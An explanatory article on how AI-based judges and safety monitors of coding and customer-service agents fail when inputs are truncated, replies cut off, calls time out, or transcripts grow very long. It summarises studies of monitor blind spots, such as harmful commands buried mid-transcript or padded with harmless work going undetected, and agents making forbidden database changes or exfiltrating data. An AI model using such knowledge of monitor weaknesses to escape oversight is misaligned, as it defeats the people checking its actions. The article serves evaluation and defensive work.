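# How model-based graders behave under timeouts, truncation and compute limits

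## What a model-based grader does and where it can run short

A model-based grader is a language model whose output other software treats as a verdict on a piece of work, such as an exam answer, a summary, a computer program, or a log of an AI agent's actions. People used to do most of this grading, or simple programs did it by counting the words an answer shared with a reference text. Word counts are unreliable when many different answers are acceptable, and people are slow and expensive, so developers now use models for much of it. The grades determine which model tops a ranking, which behavior a training run rewards, and whether an agent may run its next command.

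A model-based grader can read and write only a limited amount of text, and it has to finish before the calling software times out. Unlike a spreadsheet, which stops with an error when it runs out of memory, a grader that received only two-thirds of a document can still write a fluent assessment of it and assign a grade.

### Judges and monitors

A judge scores or compares finished answers, usually some time after another model wrote them. For example, one model answers a question about the capital of France, and a second model receives the question, the answer, and a criterion such as "The answer should name Paris as the capital of France." In Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the standard instructions are for the judge to reason in writing and then end with "GRADE: C" for correct or "GRADE: I" for incorrect (UK AISI, *Model Grading*). Other judges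 give a score, rank several answers, or pick the best one. *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) covers all of these with one formula, R = J(C₁, …, Cₙ), where J is the judge, the Cs are the candidate answers and R is the result. A larger n can make the prompt longer, because a judge that compares two long answers has to fit both into it.

A monitor reads an agent's actions or reasoning and flags harmful or unwanted behavior, live or afterwards. Many programmers now use one. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands, and its "auto mode" sends risky actions to a second model before they run. That model blocks actions that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on individual and team plans began starting in auto mode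 on August 14, with most other Claude apps to follow in late October.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor that checks an agent's actions in two stages. The monitor first answers yes or no in a single token, under an instruction to lean toward blocking, and reasons at length only if that answer flags the action. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic left those out because an agent's rationalizations could sway the monitor and tool output may carry planted instructions. So a monitor can be designed to work from partial evidence, but problems start when it is missing evidence that nobody chose to leave out.

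A judge that takes five minutes to grade a quiz answer delays a table of results, while a live monitor that takes five minutes leaves an agent idle, which gives its operator a reason to set a short deadline. If no verdict arrives in time, the software must either let the action proceed (fail open) or block it (fail closed).

### The limits on a grading call

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. A common rule of thumb puts 100 tokens of English at about 75 words.

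The context window is the largest amount of text a model can work with at once. Anthropic's *Context windows* counts everything toward this limit: the instructions, the conversation so far, documents and images, tool definitions, and the reply the model is still writing. Most of Anthropic's recent models have a window of 1 million tokens, and its other models have 200,000. A team may still give its grader far less, either because it uses a small model with a shorter window or because it limits the input to save money, since it pays for every token the grader reads.

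When material exceeds the limit, the software can either reject the request or remove part of the material before the grader reads it, which is called input truncation. Anthropic's service rejects the request with the error "prompt is too long". OpenAI offers both options through a truncation setting, described in its *Module* reference. The default, "disabled", makes the request fail, while "auto" drops items from the beginning of the conversation until the rest fits.

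An output limit caps the number of tokens a grader can write in one reply. The caller sets it for each request, up to 128,000 tokens on Anthropic's models with the large window. A low limit is risky even when the verdict is a single word, because many current models produce reasoning tokens before their visible answer, and both OpenAI and Anthropic count these against the limit. OpenAI says reasoning can take from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, depending on the problem, and advises developers new to these models to reserve at least 25,000 for reasoning and answer together. A reply that reaches the limit comes back with the status "incomplete", sometimes before the model has written any visible text, and the caller still pays for the tokens.

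A grader's reasoning budget is the number of tokens it may spend thinking before it must give a verdict. Callers often have only loose control over this budget. OpenAI's service, for example, takes an effort setting, which on some models runs from "none" to "max", but the amount of reasoning at a given setting still varies with the task. The output limit is a fixed cap, and a cap large enough for one item can be too small for the next.

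In grading, a timeout is a call that the software abandons because no complete reply arrived before the deadline. The caller can set the deadline (an example in Google Cloud's *Retry strategy* allows 120 seconds), and the service may have its own. Anthropic's service, for instance, returns a timeout error when its deadline passes. Software often tries again, and Anthropic's own programming library retries twice by default after a server error.

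### The four steps

Between the evidence and the figure in a results table, a grading call goes through four steps. Software assembles a prompt, the model generates at most B tokens, a parser extracts a verdict, and more software aggregates the verdicts. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJURY*, write the first three as nested functions, which in plain text come to:

```
verdict = PARSE(DECODE_B(PROMPT(question, reference, response)))
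```

The steps run from the inside out, starting with PROMPT, which fills in a template. The question is the task given to the other model, the reference is the right answer or the criterion, and the response is the work being graded. For a monitor, these become the user's request, the rules about what to block, and the proposed action. PROMPT is ordinary code, and its author may have written it to cut text to length.

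In DECODE_B, the language model writes one token after another until it finishes or reaches B. On the services above, B includes the reasoning. The model usually draws each token at random from a weighted list of candidates, so a borderline answer can receive a C on one run and an I on another from the same prompt. UK AISI recommends setting the temperature, which controls this randomness, to zero where the model accepts that, and warns that some disagreement between runs can remain.

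PARSE turns the grader's text into a label. The parser in Inspect searches for the last grade in the reply, so that an earlier "GRADE: C" the judge copied from the response does not count. It matches characters without interpreting what the judge meant. When a parser finds no match, it may return "undefined", raise an error, or fall back on a default grade, depending on how its author wrote it.

Aggregation is not part of the formula because it combines many verdicts. It may produce an average over a test set, a win rate between two models, or a reward for a training step. A live monitor hardly aggregates, since a single verdict decides whether an output is allowed or blocked.

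### One call with numbers

Suppose a team wants to know whether a coding agent finished its task without changing any file it had no permission to touch. The agent's transcript runs to 90,000 tokens, about as long as a short novel. The judge accepts 64,000 tokens of input, may write 1,000, and has 30 seconds. (The figures are made up.)

The instructions and task description take 2,000 tokens, which leaves 62,000 for the transcript, so 28,000 tokens, or 31 percent of it, must be cut. If the software drops the oldest part, the judge doesn't receive those first 28,000 tokens. Suppose the agent overwrote a protected file around token 12,000. The rest of the session looks clean, so the judge writes "GRADE: C", which is reasonable given the text it received.

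Those 62,000 tokens may instead contain everything the judge needs, but it can still run out of room for its reply. It works through the session command by command and reaches its 1,000-token limit before it has written a grade. Anthropic's service returns this reply as a success. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* distinguishes errors, which mean that a request failed, from stop reasons, which are a field in every successful response. The field is "end_turn" if the reply ended naturally and "max_tokens" if it hit its limit. Software that ignores the field passes the unfinished reply to the parser.

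The deadline can end the call before either of those. Suppose the deadline is 30 seconds and the service takes 10 seconds to process the prompt. The judge then has 20 seconds to write, so it needs to produce 50 tokens a second to use its full allowance of 1,000. At 30 tokens a second, it has written only 600 when the software ends the call. If the software tries twice more and those calls also time out, the team waits 90 seconds and gets no grade. Raising the output limit can make this worse, because a longer reply takes more time. At 50 tokens a second, a reply of 25,000 tokens, the reserve that OpenAI suggests, takes more than eight minutes. A sensible output limit therefore depends on the deadline.

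Truncation can also cause the parser to record the wrong grade. Inspect takes the last grade in a reply, which protects against stray grades in the middle, but only if the judge gets as far as its final grade. Suppose the judge writes at token 700 that the session would deserve "GRADE: C" if the agent had asked first, then hits its token cap before writing the final "GRADE: I". The parser then records a C.

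| Where the call runs short | What the results file shows | What would give it away |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt loses 28,000 tokens | C, like any sound grade | An input count of 64,000 next to a transcript of 90,000 |
| The reply stops before any grade | No verdict, or a failing score if the software fills the gap | The stop reason |
| The 30 seconds run out | A timeout error, or an empty entry | The error, if the software kept it |
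| The parser picks up a stray grade | C | The stop reason and the full text of the reply |

Conventions differ on how to record an item whose grade is missing. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy*, which treats the grader as part of the measuring instrument, records an item as unscored if the parser could not extract its grade, and leaves it out of the average. In a library from the AI company Thinking Machines, *tinker_cookbook.exceptions.EvalGradingError* instead counts an item as a failure, with a reward of 0, if the judge's reply was unreadable. Anyone who reads only the scores will mistake that 0 for a bad answer.

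### Three ways to behave under a limit

A grader's accuracy may decline gradually as a limit tightens. For example, on a large set of items with known correct grades, it might grade 90% correctly with a generous budget, 86% with half that budget and 80% with a quarter. The decline can't be seen in a single verdict, but a team can measure it across the set and decide how much accuracy to give up to save time or money.

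A failure is visible when the grader returns no verdict and the record shows an error, a timeout or an unscored entry. Visible failures lower coverage, the share of items with a usable verdict, and can distort an average if the hard items fail most often. But the team can count the failures, look at what they have in common, and rerun those items with higher limits.

The remaining possibility is that the grader returns a confident verdict without having had the material, or the room to reason, that it needed. This is a silent failure, because the grade looks the same in the results as a sound one. The verdict may still be correct. If the agent in the example had behaved well from the start, its C would have been correct, but the judge would still have had no grounds for it.

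This failure is hard to separate sharply from gradual decline, since each wrong grade on a declining curve also looks normal by itself. In practice, the two differ in whether the team's measurements showed that errors were likely. A curve based only on short transcripts that fit within the grader's input limit doesn't show how the grader will handle a transcript that lost its first third.

Silent failure does the most harm, partly because every transcript still gets a grade and nothing prompts anyone to look for a problem. The errors also don't cancel out over a large test set, as random errors roughly would, because input truncation affects the longest transcripts and, under a fixed rule, always removes the same part of them. If the judge's task is to find violations, removing one can turn an I into a C but not a C into an I, so the errors lean toward passing. If the task requires proof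 of success, the errors may lean toward failing, because the software may have cut the proof. Repeating the call doesn't help, since ten runs on the same truncated transcript may well agree, and their agreement will look like confirmation.

The damage also depends on how the verdict is used. In an offline evaluation, a team that kept its transcripts can grade them again. In training, a fault is harder to correct because the model has already learned from the reward by the time someone finds it. The difference between a timeout and an unfounded verdict is greatest for a live monitor. A timeout under a fail-closed rule delays the agent by 30 seconds, but an unfounded decision not to block lets the agent delete files that may not be recoverable.

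## When part of the evidence is cut before grading

Software usually shortens a grader's input with a fixed rule, such as "keep the last 62,000 tokens", regardless of what the text contains. Whether the cut makes the verdict less accurate depends on where the decisive passage was, what the grader has to establish, and whether the grader would have used that passage at all. The only way to find out whether it would have used the passage is to grade the same work again with nothing removed.

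### Ways of shortening the input

The simplest rules cut by position. The coding agent in the previous section left a transcript of 90,000 tokens, and the judge had room for 62,000. The software could keep the first 62,000 tokens, the last 62,000, or 31,000 from each end. Keeping only the last 62,000 removed the agent's violation, around token 12,000, but either of the other options would have preserved it. If the agent had overwritten the protected file at token 45,000 instead, keeping both ends would have been the only option that removed the violation.

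Other rules are based on the structure of the transcript. They may shorten each tool result (the text that a file read, web search or database query returns to the agent), or keep only the agent's most recent steps. A language model can also summarize the material before grading, but this takes more compute.

| Method | What the grader loses | A mistake this can cause |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the head | The ending, including the final state of the work | Passing an agent that broke its own fix in the last few steps |
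| Keep the tail | The opening, which often holds the task, the rules and the user's permissions | Missing an early violation, or flagging an action that the user had approved |
| Keep both ends | The middle, where an agent does most of its work | Passing a session with a sensible plan, a polite ending and a serious error in between |
| Cap each tool result | Everything past the cap in each file or record | Treating an order's status as unknown because the status field came late in the record |
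| Sliding window of recent steps | Anything older than the window | Missing harm that builds up over many small steps |
| Summary | Exact wording, and whatever the summarizer left out | Accepting the summarizer's mistake as a fact |

A transcript with capped tool results is especially easy to mistake for a complete one, because it still lists every step.

### Trimmed transcripts on tau2-bench

In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran agents through 2,160 customer-service conversations from tau2-bench. In this benchmark, an agent talks to a simulated airline or retail customer and can change records in a database. A written policy sets out which changes it may make. The benchmark scores each conversation by comparing the outcome, mainly the final state of the database, with a correct answer prepared in advance. Im also gave each transcript to a judge, GPT-4.1-mini, which passed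 or failed it without seeing the correct answer.

Im's code shortened the judge's input by keeping only the first 600 characters of each tool result. If a transcript exceeded 12,000 characters, the code kept only its beginning and end, with the marker "...[trimmed]..." at the cut. That limit is roughly 3,000 tokens, far less than the context windows described earlier, so it came from the code and not from the model.

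The judge passed 929 of the 1,007 conversations that the benchmark's own scoring failed. Im and a colleague then independently labeled 120 conversations by hand. After weighting this sample to represent all 2,160, Im estimated that the judge passed work that the human labelers failed in 39.9% of conversations, and made the opposite mistake in only 1.8%. The judge also passed all 11 of the labeled conversations in which the agent changed the database when it should have refused, for example by cancelling a reservation that the policy did not allow it to cancel.

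Trimming accounts for little or none of the judge's bias toward passing, although the missing text could have contained the facts that made a cancellation improper. Im tested the effect of trimming by running the judge again on the full transcripts of the 120 labeled conversations, 57 of which exceeded 12,000 characters. The judge's agreement with the human labels on whether the agent had handled the task correctly rose from 58.4% to 60.4%, which is within the margin of error. Its verdict changed in only eight conversations, five of them from fail to pass. It still passed 10 of the 11 forbidden changes. A second version of the judge, which also received the policy, passed all 11 with both the trimmed and the full transcripts.

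The choice of judge model mattered more. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger judge, passed 6 of the 11 forbidden changes when it had the full transcripts but not the policy. With the policy, it caught all 11 but also failed 40 of the 55 conversations that human graders had judged correct in every respect.

These results don't show that trimming is safe in general. In 53 conversations, the people thought the agent had made the wrong decision about changing the database. GPT-4.1-mini marked only 8 of these as failures with trimmed input and 6 with full input, so its accuracy on them was already too low for trimming to reduce it much. Im ran GPT-5.6 Sol only on full transcripts, so we don't know how much accuracy a judge that can use the missing text would lose without it. Trimming also saved very little money, because judging the 120 full transcripts, with and without the policy, cost 64 cents in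 total.

### A monitor that lost the proof it needed

In the same experiment, trimming did mislead another grader. Some of the agents worked under a monitor that checked each proposed database change before it ran. Im calls this monitor a verifier. It received the policy and a digest of the conversation, made up of the 20 most recent messages, each cut to its first 800 characters. If the digest exceeded 6,000 characters, the code kept only the last 8 messages, so a single extra character could remove 12 messages from the verifier's view.

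Im traced two retail conversations that the judge passed, although the verifier had rejected legitimate requests in both. In one, a customer wanted to modify an order that was still pending. The status field that confirmed this came at character 950 of a 1,304-character tool result, past the cap. The verifier rejected the change five times, mostly on the ground that the conversation did not confirm the order's status, and the software then blocked it. In the other, five long tool results pushed the digest over its limit, and the eight messages that remained did not include the step in which the customer had proved their identity. The verifier rejected three drafts, twice on the ground that the customer had not been authenticated, and the agent gave up.

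The verifier's errors went in the opposite direction from the judge's because the verifier required proof that a change was allowed, and it treated missing text as a lack of permission.

It is less clear how often this happened. In retail, 59.4% of tool results were longer than 800 characters, compared with 27.5% in the airline conversations, so the cap removed text far more often in retail. The strictest version of the monitor also seemed to do the most harm there. With GPT-4.1 as the agent, it turned 17 successful outcomes into failures and 4 failures into successes. That difference was not statistically significant after Im corrected for the number of tests, and Im did not measure how much of it the digest caused.

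Human graders can also receive truncated evidence. Before the hand labeling began, Im found that the software preparing transcripts for the two human labelers was cutting tool results short, and fixed it.

### How much history a monitor needs

A live monitor has to judge each step as it happens, so a sliding window is a natural way to save time. In *StepShield*, Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026) measured what is lost with different windows. The StepShield benchmark consists of coding-agent sessions written by language models. In some sessions, the agent departs from its task and does something harmful, such as copying secret keys to an outside server. Each of these "rogue" sessions is labeled with the step where the harmful behavior starts.

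The main measure is the early intervention rate, which is the share of flagged rogue sessions where the first flag comes early. If the harmful behavior starts at step r and the monitor first raises a flag at step d, the flag counts as early when r ≤ d ≤ r + 3. A flag before step r does not count as early, because the agent has not yet done anything wrong. Recall is the share of all rogue sessions that the monitor flags at any point.

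The monitor was GPT-4.1-mini, and the comparison used 639 rogue sessions:

| What the monitor receives | Early intervention rate | Recall | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current step only | 0.52 | 0.58 | 510 ms |
| Current step and 3 before it | 0.56 | 0.60 | 620 ms |
| Current step and 5 before it | 0.59 | 0.62 | 710 ms |
| Current step and all before it | 0.55 | 0.60 | 850 ms |

Multiplying the two rates shows that the monitor caught about 37% of all rogue sessions in time when given five preceding steps, 33% when given the full history and 30% when given the current step alone.

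Felicia and colleagues conclude that five steps is the best setting and that older steps only dilute the signal, but their evidence for preferring five steps to the full history is weak. They give no confidence intervals for this comparison, and with fewer than 400 flagged sessions in each setting, chance could easily move a rate by two or three points. The seven-point gap between the current step alone and five preceding steps is more convincing. Sessions in StepShield run from 3 to 20 steps, so "all" means at most 19 earlier steps, and an operator can't use the result to choose a window for an agent that works for a whole day.

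With the five-step window, the early intervention rate was 0.71 on sessions of 3 to 8 steps and 0.47 on sessions of 15 to 20. The window covers most of a short session but only about a third of a long one, so lost history could explain some of the drop. But the rate for a monitor that only matched text patterns also fell, from 0.34 to 0.18, which suggests that long sessions are harder for other reasons too.

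Some monitors are probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes as it processes each token) instead of its text. Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, trained probes to predict from a model's prompt and reasoning whether its final answer would be harmful. They scored each probe by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen harmful case above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 50% is chance.

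Probes that used only the last token averaged 72.0%, compared with 92.5% for probes that pooled all tokens by keeping the strongest value of each internal feature, and 91.3% for probes that took the mean. The last-token probe did worse in all 28 combinations of model and training data. Its output, on a scale from 0 to 1, also changed by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next, so the prediction depended heavily on which token came last.

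The model had the whole trace available when it computed its last activation, so this isn't input truncation in the usual sense. Still, the result suggests that a probe with a limited budget should pool whatever part of the trace it has rather than rely on a single point. Chrabąszcz and colleagues also found that the model's written reasoning and its final answer differed in harmfulness in 3% to 12% of cases. A monitor that sees only the reasoning can misjudge those cases even if it assesses the reasoning correctly.

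### When the source document is missing

Many judges check an answer against a source, such as a news article or the passages that a search system retrieved. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, measured what happens when the judge doesn't receive the source. They kept the judge and its instructions the same and changed only the material it received.

In one example, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The answer was that the retrieved passages were not enough to determine the cost, but one of them gave a price range per square foot. The answer sounds careful, and without the passages the judge found nothing wrong with it in three separate runs. The same judge flagged it when given the passages.

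A grader cannot detect errors of this sort without the source because the answer contains no sign of them. Kumar and colleagues sorted 49 categories of error by where the evidence for them lies. Adding the source lowered the share of errors found by an average of 10 points when the evidence was entirely in the answer, as with a clumsy sentence, but raised it by 21 points when the evidence was entirely outside the answer. Checking the answer for internal contradictions was no substitute for the source. On one dataset, it cut the share of errors found from 65% to 30% because most of the wrong answers were internally consistent.

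A better model didn't make up for the missing source either. Three judges graded 1,100 claims that people had labeled as supported or unsupported, and the most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much per token as the cheapest. Their balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on supported and unsupported claims, so guessing gives 0.5) was between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it.

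Without the source, the judges flagged 73% to 80% of the text in answers that contained no errors, compared with 25% to 57% when they had it. Kumar and colleagues had asked the judges to look for defects, and with nothing to check against, the judges objected to correct statements too. So a judge that loses its source can become harsher or more lenient, depending partly on its instructions.

### Choosing what to keep

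A judge may need only a small part of the source if the software picks the right part. On 166 answers, Kumar and colleagues gave a judge the three source sentences closest to each claim, which came to 11% of the source. The judge found 90.8% of the marked errors, against 92.7% with the full source. False alarms rose a little, from 3.36 to 3.73 per correct answer. When the judge received the source without those sentences, false alarms nearly tripled. A rule that keeps only the start or end of a document selects text by position, so it may cut the sentences the judge needs.

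Selecting text this way can also miss relevant evidence, because it starts from the claims in the answer and won't retrieve a warning that the answer should have mentioned but left out.

Summaries are riskier. Kumar and colleagues tested whether a human-written summary could replace a news article when a judge was checking other summaries of that article. The judge's balanced accuracy fell from 0.769 with the article to 0.552 with only the human-written summary, no better than the 0.565 it reached with neither. Even a good summary leaves things out, so the judge flagged true sentences that the human-written summary didn't cover. Adding this summary to the full article also did harm, lowering balanced accuracy to 0.618 even though the summary was correct.

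This result comes from one dataset and one judge, and it doesn't apply to every task. On questions with a single right answer, a judge scored 0.919 when given the reference answer and 0.852 when given the background passage. A short substitute can work if it contains the fact that decides the verdict. In a related test, the judge first restated a long source in its own words, with the source still available. Its accuracy fell from 0.700 to 0.665, although the restatements were largely faithful.

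The instructions can also go missing, for instance when software drops the oldest part of a conversation. Kumar and colleagues simulated this by hiding requirements on format, length and wording from a judge but leaving the user's basic request visible. The answering model then revised its work using the judge's feedback. Across 300 responses, the share of requirements met fell by 8.0 points, because the revisions broke 66 requirements that the model had already met and fixed only 28. When the model was told to revise without any feedback from a judge, the share rose by 5.9 points.

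### What to trim first

A judge's prompt usually has several parts, so the software needs an order for shortening them. In *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (Fetanat, 2026), judges graded Python programs without running them. Each prompt contained the problem, a reference solution and the program to be graded. If the combined text was too long, the software trimmed the problem first, then the program, and the reference solution last.

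Trimming in this order protects the known solution that the judge compares the program with. But the problem statement may contain a requirement, such as what to do with an empty list, that explains why the two programs differ. If trimming removes that requirement, the judge may mark down a correct program for not resembling the reference. If trimming reaches the program itself, the judge may grade it without seeing the end.

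Fetanat repeated an earlier evaluation on 421 coding problems. The base model behaved as before, but two versions with further training wrote code that Python could not parse in 63% and 67% of their answers, up from less than 1%. Nearly all the errors were extra or mismatched closing brackets. The strong judge, Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct, approved about 60% of these broken programs.

The main scores barely changed. For one of the two versions, the chance that the judge would approve at least one of 32 attempts at a problem fell from 96.67% to 93.95%. With 128 attempts, the judge approved at least one on 96.44% of problems, while at least one passed the tests on 28.27%. The test figure is artificially low because many prompts left out a function name that the tests required. The missing names don't explain why the broken programs failed, though, since none of those programs could run.

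Trimming probably explains little of this. Fetanat did not measure it for the two damaged versions, but in a sample of 1,280 prompts from the base model, the longest was 1,187 tokens and the limit was 4,096. In a separate test, Fetanat added one extra bracket to answers from the base model that Python could parse, whether or not they solved the problem. The judge approved 84.1% of these answers before the change and 60.2% afterward. Prompts as short as those in the sample would have fitted easily, so the judge most likely received the whole program and approved it anyway. As on tau2-bench, restoring the full input would not have fixed the judge.

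### Answers that were unfinished when graded

Sometimes the model being tested reaches its output limit or runs out of time before grading begins. The judge then receives everything the model wrote, but the answer is unfinished. The programs in Fetanat's study were broken for other reasons. Only 1 of 36,051 invalid answers from one version ended the way a cut-off program typically does, so the judge's 60% approval rate can't be applied to half-written code.

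In a study of multi-model routing, where software decides which model should answer each question, judges gave truncated answers a score of 0 or 1. The effect of truncation was therefore counted as a lack of ability. Routing scores are meant to show which model is good at what, so the router could choose another model over one that writes long answers simply because the output limit was too low for it.

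An unfinished run can still be successful. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of tasks that agents carry out in a computer's command line, 11.8% of the graded runs that had timed out passed. The benchmark uses test programs to check the result of the agent's work, so an agent that has fixed a bug can pass even if it is still double-checking the fix when time runs out. A judge that reads the transcript may fail the same run because the agent never said it had finished.

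An answer that stops in the middle of a sentence can have at least three histories, and they call for different treatment:

- The model stopped by itself. The answer is incomplete, and the judge should grade it as it stands.
- The model reached a limit. If the limit is part of the task, as in a timed exam, a low score is fair. If the purpose is to find out what the model can do, the team should raise the limit and run it again, or leave the item unscored.
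- The model finished, but the grading software shortened its answer. A low score would then be a mistake about text that exists, and the team should grade the full answer.

The judge often can't distinguish these three cases, because the text it receives may be identical in all of them. The surrounding software can, because the stop reason described in the previous section shows whether the model reached its output limit, and the code that trims the prompt can record how much it removed. Unless the software passes this information on, the judge may either penalize the model for the missing ending or grade the response as if the ending were fine.

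### Telling the grader what is missing

Im's prompt described the transcript as full even when the code had removed the middle. Only the marker at the cut indicated otherwise. The error probably made little difference in that study, since using the full transcripts hardly changed the verdicts, but a prompt should not describe evidence as complete when it isn't.

The best evidence on what a warning can do comes from a slightly different problem, a reference list with gaps. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) asked judges to check answers that cited internet standards. Some answers cited a standard that a newer one had replaced. The judge received the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents, so it could often work out that one had replaced the other. In some conditions it also received a line from a record of replacements, but the researchers had deleted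 half of the record's entries. For a deleted entry, the record listed the outdated standard as still in force.

The table shows how many of the 24 affected errors each judge caught.

| Judge | Documents only | Record says "in force" | Record says "no replacement recorded" | Record marked as unverified | Record with a warning that it is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
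| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

All four judges did worse with the incomplete record than with no record. Most of the missed errors were silent failures, in which the judge passed the answer without raising any concern. The wording "no replacement recorded" was literally true, but every judge still did worse with it than with no record. The judges treated the absence of an entry as evidence that nothing had changed.

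Telling the judges that the record was incomplete restored nearly all the lost catches for Gemini and GPT-5.5. Claude also returned to its earlier level, but it had lost only eight catches, too few for the recovery to be statistically significant after correction. Gemma recovered 5 of its 13 lost catches. So a warning can help, but a team would have to test it on its own judge.

The warning also brought back false alarms. Shah and colleagues included 48 correct answers citing a standard that a newer document had updated but not replaced. With the incomplete record and no warning, GPT-5.5 and Gemini wrongly flagged none of these. With the warning, they flagged 8 and 6, the same numbers as when they had no record. The record was right about all 48, so the judges had apparently stopped using it entirely instead of working out where it might be wrong.

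Shah and colleagues' results suggest that the notice should be specific, though they didn't test shortened answers or transcripts. "Some material may be missing" gives a judge reason to doubt everything, while a judge can identify which conclusions are unsafe from "The last 504 characters of this tool result were removed." For the order on tau2-bench, the specific notice would have shown the verifier that the status field might be in the missing part.

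A judge also needs a way to report that it can't decide. In another test, Shah and colleagues let the judges report that the record and the documents conflicted. Gemini used this option on 14 of the 24 affected answers, nearly all of which it had previously passed without comment. The other three judges each used it on at most three answers.

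## When the record fits but is too long to read well

The 90,000-token transcript from the first section fits easily in a context window of 1 million tokens, so a judge with that window receives the whole transcript, including the passage in which the agent overwrites the protected file. The judge may still pass the agent. *Context Rot* (Hong, Troynikov and Huber, 2025) found that models became less accurate as their input grew, even on a task as simple as copying a series of repeated words. If the judge fails to use the passage, the effect on the verdict is the same as if the passage were missing, but the failure is harder to notice because the input token count matches the length of the transcript.

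### Harmful commands in very long coding sessions

Transcripts of coding agents often exceed 500,000 tokens, but earlier tests of monitors rarely used any longer than 100,000. *Classifier Context Rot* (Martin and Roger, May 2026) measures how well monitors work at the longer lengths. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, at several levels of reasoning effort, were each given a whole transcript and asked for one true-or-false verdict on whether it contained harmful actions. Their instructions resembled those Anthropic uses to check transcripts after the fact. The verdict had to come on the first line of the reply, so a monitor could reason beforehand only in its hidden thinking.

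Martin and Roger built their long transcripts in two ways:

- **Inserted commands.** They took a clean transcript from Claude Code and attached a harmful command to one of the agent's own commands. It either sent the user's data to an outside server or downloaded a script and ran it. These attacks are obvious to anyone who reads that line.
- **Padded transcripts.** They took transcripts from MonitorBench, an existing test set, in which an agent maliciously disables a firewall. They then joined clean Claude Code transcripts to the front, or to both ends. This harm is subtler.

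A monitor can catch every harmful action by flagging every transcript, so a detection rate means little without the false alarm rate. Martin and Roger adjusted the prompt for each model until it flagged fewer than 2% of clean transcripts. They did not measure the exact rate, so comparisons between models are less reliable than comparisons of one model across transcript lengths.

When 800,000 tokens of harmless work preceded the firewall transcripts, the monitors missed the harmful action 2 to 30 times as often as in the original transcripts. These multiples depend heavily on the original miss rate. A hypothetical monitor whose miss rate rises from 1% to 30% misses 30 times as often, but it still catches more than one whose miss rate doubles from 40% to 80%. The obvious inserted commands also became harder to find, and none of the three monitors caught all of them in the long transcripts.

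Detection depended on position as well as length. Monitors had the most trouble finding inserted commands in the middle of a transcript, especially when they ran without extended thinking. In the padded test, the detection rate without extended thinking fell to 5% when 500,000 tokens came before the harmful transcript and 100,000 came after. The monitor may also have flagged up to 2% of clean transcripts, so it could barely tell harmful sessions from harmless ones. Opus 4.6 with extended thinking also lost accuracy, but much less. More reasoning usually improved detection in the other tests too. However, Opus 4.6 did not use a larger thinking budget when given one, and extra budget did not help GPT-5.4 on the firewall transcripts with padding in front.

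### What repaired the loss and what didn't

One remedy is to check a session repeatedly as it grows. Each check covers everything up to the agent's latest action, so a harmful action is still near the end of the text when the monitor first receives it. Martin and Roger found that more frequent checks could catch more. This fits the weak evidence from StepShield in the previous section that a monitor with a short window can outperform one with the full history.

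Repeated checks use a lot of compute because each one processes the earlier text again. Ten evenly spaced checks on a session of 1 million tokens add up to 5.5 million tokens of input. Repeated checks also create more chances for a false alarm. If each check wrongly flagged 2% of clean sessions and the checks were independent, ten checks would flag 18% of clean sessions. The real figure would probably be lower because the checks share most of their text, but a team should measure it before choosing how often to check.

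A remedy that takes less compute is to insert, after every tool call, a reminder to look for malicious actions. This helped the monitors find the obvious inserted commands, but it did not help with the firewall transcripts when they had 300,000 tokens of padding on either side.

Martin and Roger also trained GPT-4.1 further, using examples of up to 65,000 tokens. After training on real transcripts with one-line attacks inserted, the model was much better at finding similar insertions but showed no statistically significant gain on the padded firewall transcripts. A second training set consisted of artificial office records, such as a log of spending approvals, together with a policy on who needed approval for what. Training on these made the model slightly better at finding inserted commands but worse on the firewall transcripts, and more varied records didn't help. The gain from the first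 set suggests that models can do better at this task than they normally do, but neither set produced a monitor that would be much better in real use.

In these tests, every harmful action occupied a short stretch of the transcript, so the figures don't cover harm that builds up over a whole session. The padded transcripts also joined unrelated sessions, whereas a real session of that length usually concerns one project. The sudden changes of subject might make the harmful part easier to spot than in practice, or they might confuse the monitor.

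### Suspicion of harmless runs

*Paranoid Monitors* (Yang, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) found a different kind of error at much shorter lengths. The monitors, Claude models from the 3.5 to the 4.5 generation, checked an agent that reads a user's email, works out how much she owes her friends, and pays them. Each monitor received the entire run and gave it a suspicion score from 1 to 5.

The researchers lengthened the runs to more than 50,000 tokens by adding harmless email and file searches. They then planted one of four violations: a payment to a misspelled address, a payment to the wrong person, a large payment split into several small ones, or spending from a category the user had ruled out. Every harmful run had a harmless twin without the violation. The main measure compares the two groups:

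```
suspicion gap = mean score of harmful runs - mean score of harmless runs
```

When runs were longer than about 30,000 tokens, the standard monitors rated harmless runs as more suspicious than harmful ones. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the stronger models in the test, harmful and harmless runs of 50,000 tokens or more were rated nearly equally suspicious. An operator can't fix this by moving the alarm threshold, because lowering it would mostly add false alarms and raising it would mostly add misses.

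The share of inserted text also jumped at 30,000 tokens, from 10% to 47% in the runs with a misspelled address and from 2% to 47% in the runs with a wrong recipient. The inserted text itself may therefore have confused the monitors. But Sonnet 4.5's gap also collapsed in the split-payment runs, where inserted text made up only 6% to 10% of the record at every length, which suggests that length is partly responsible.

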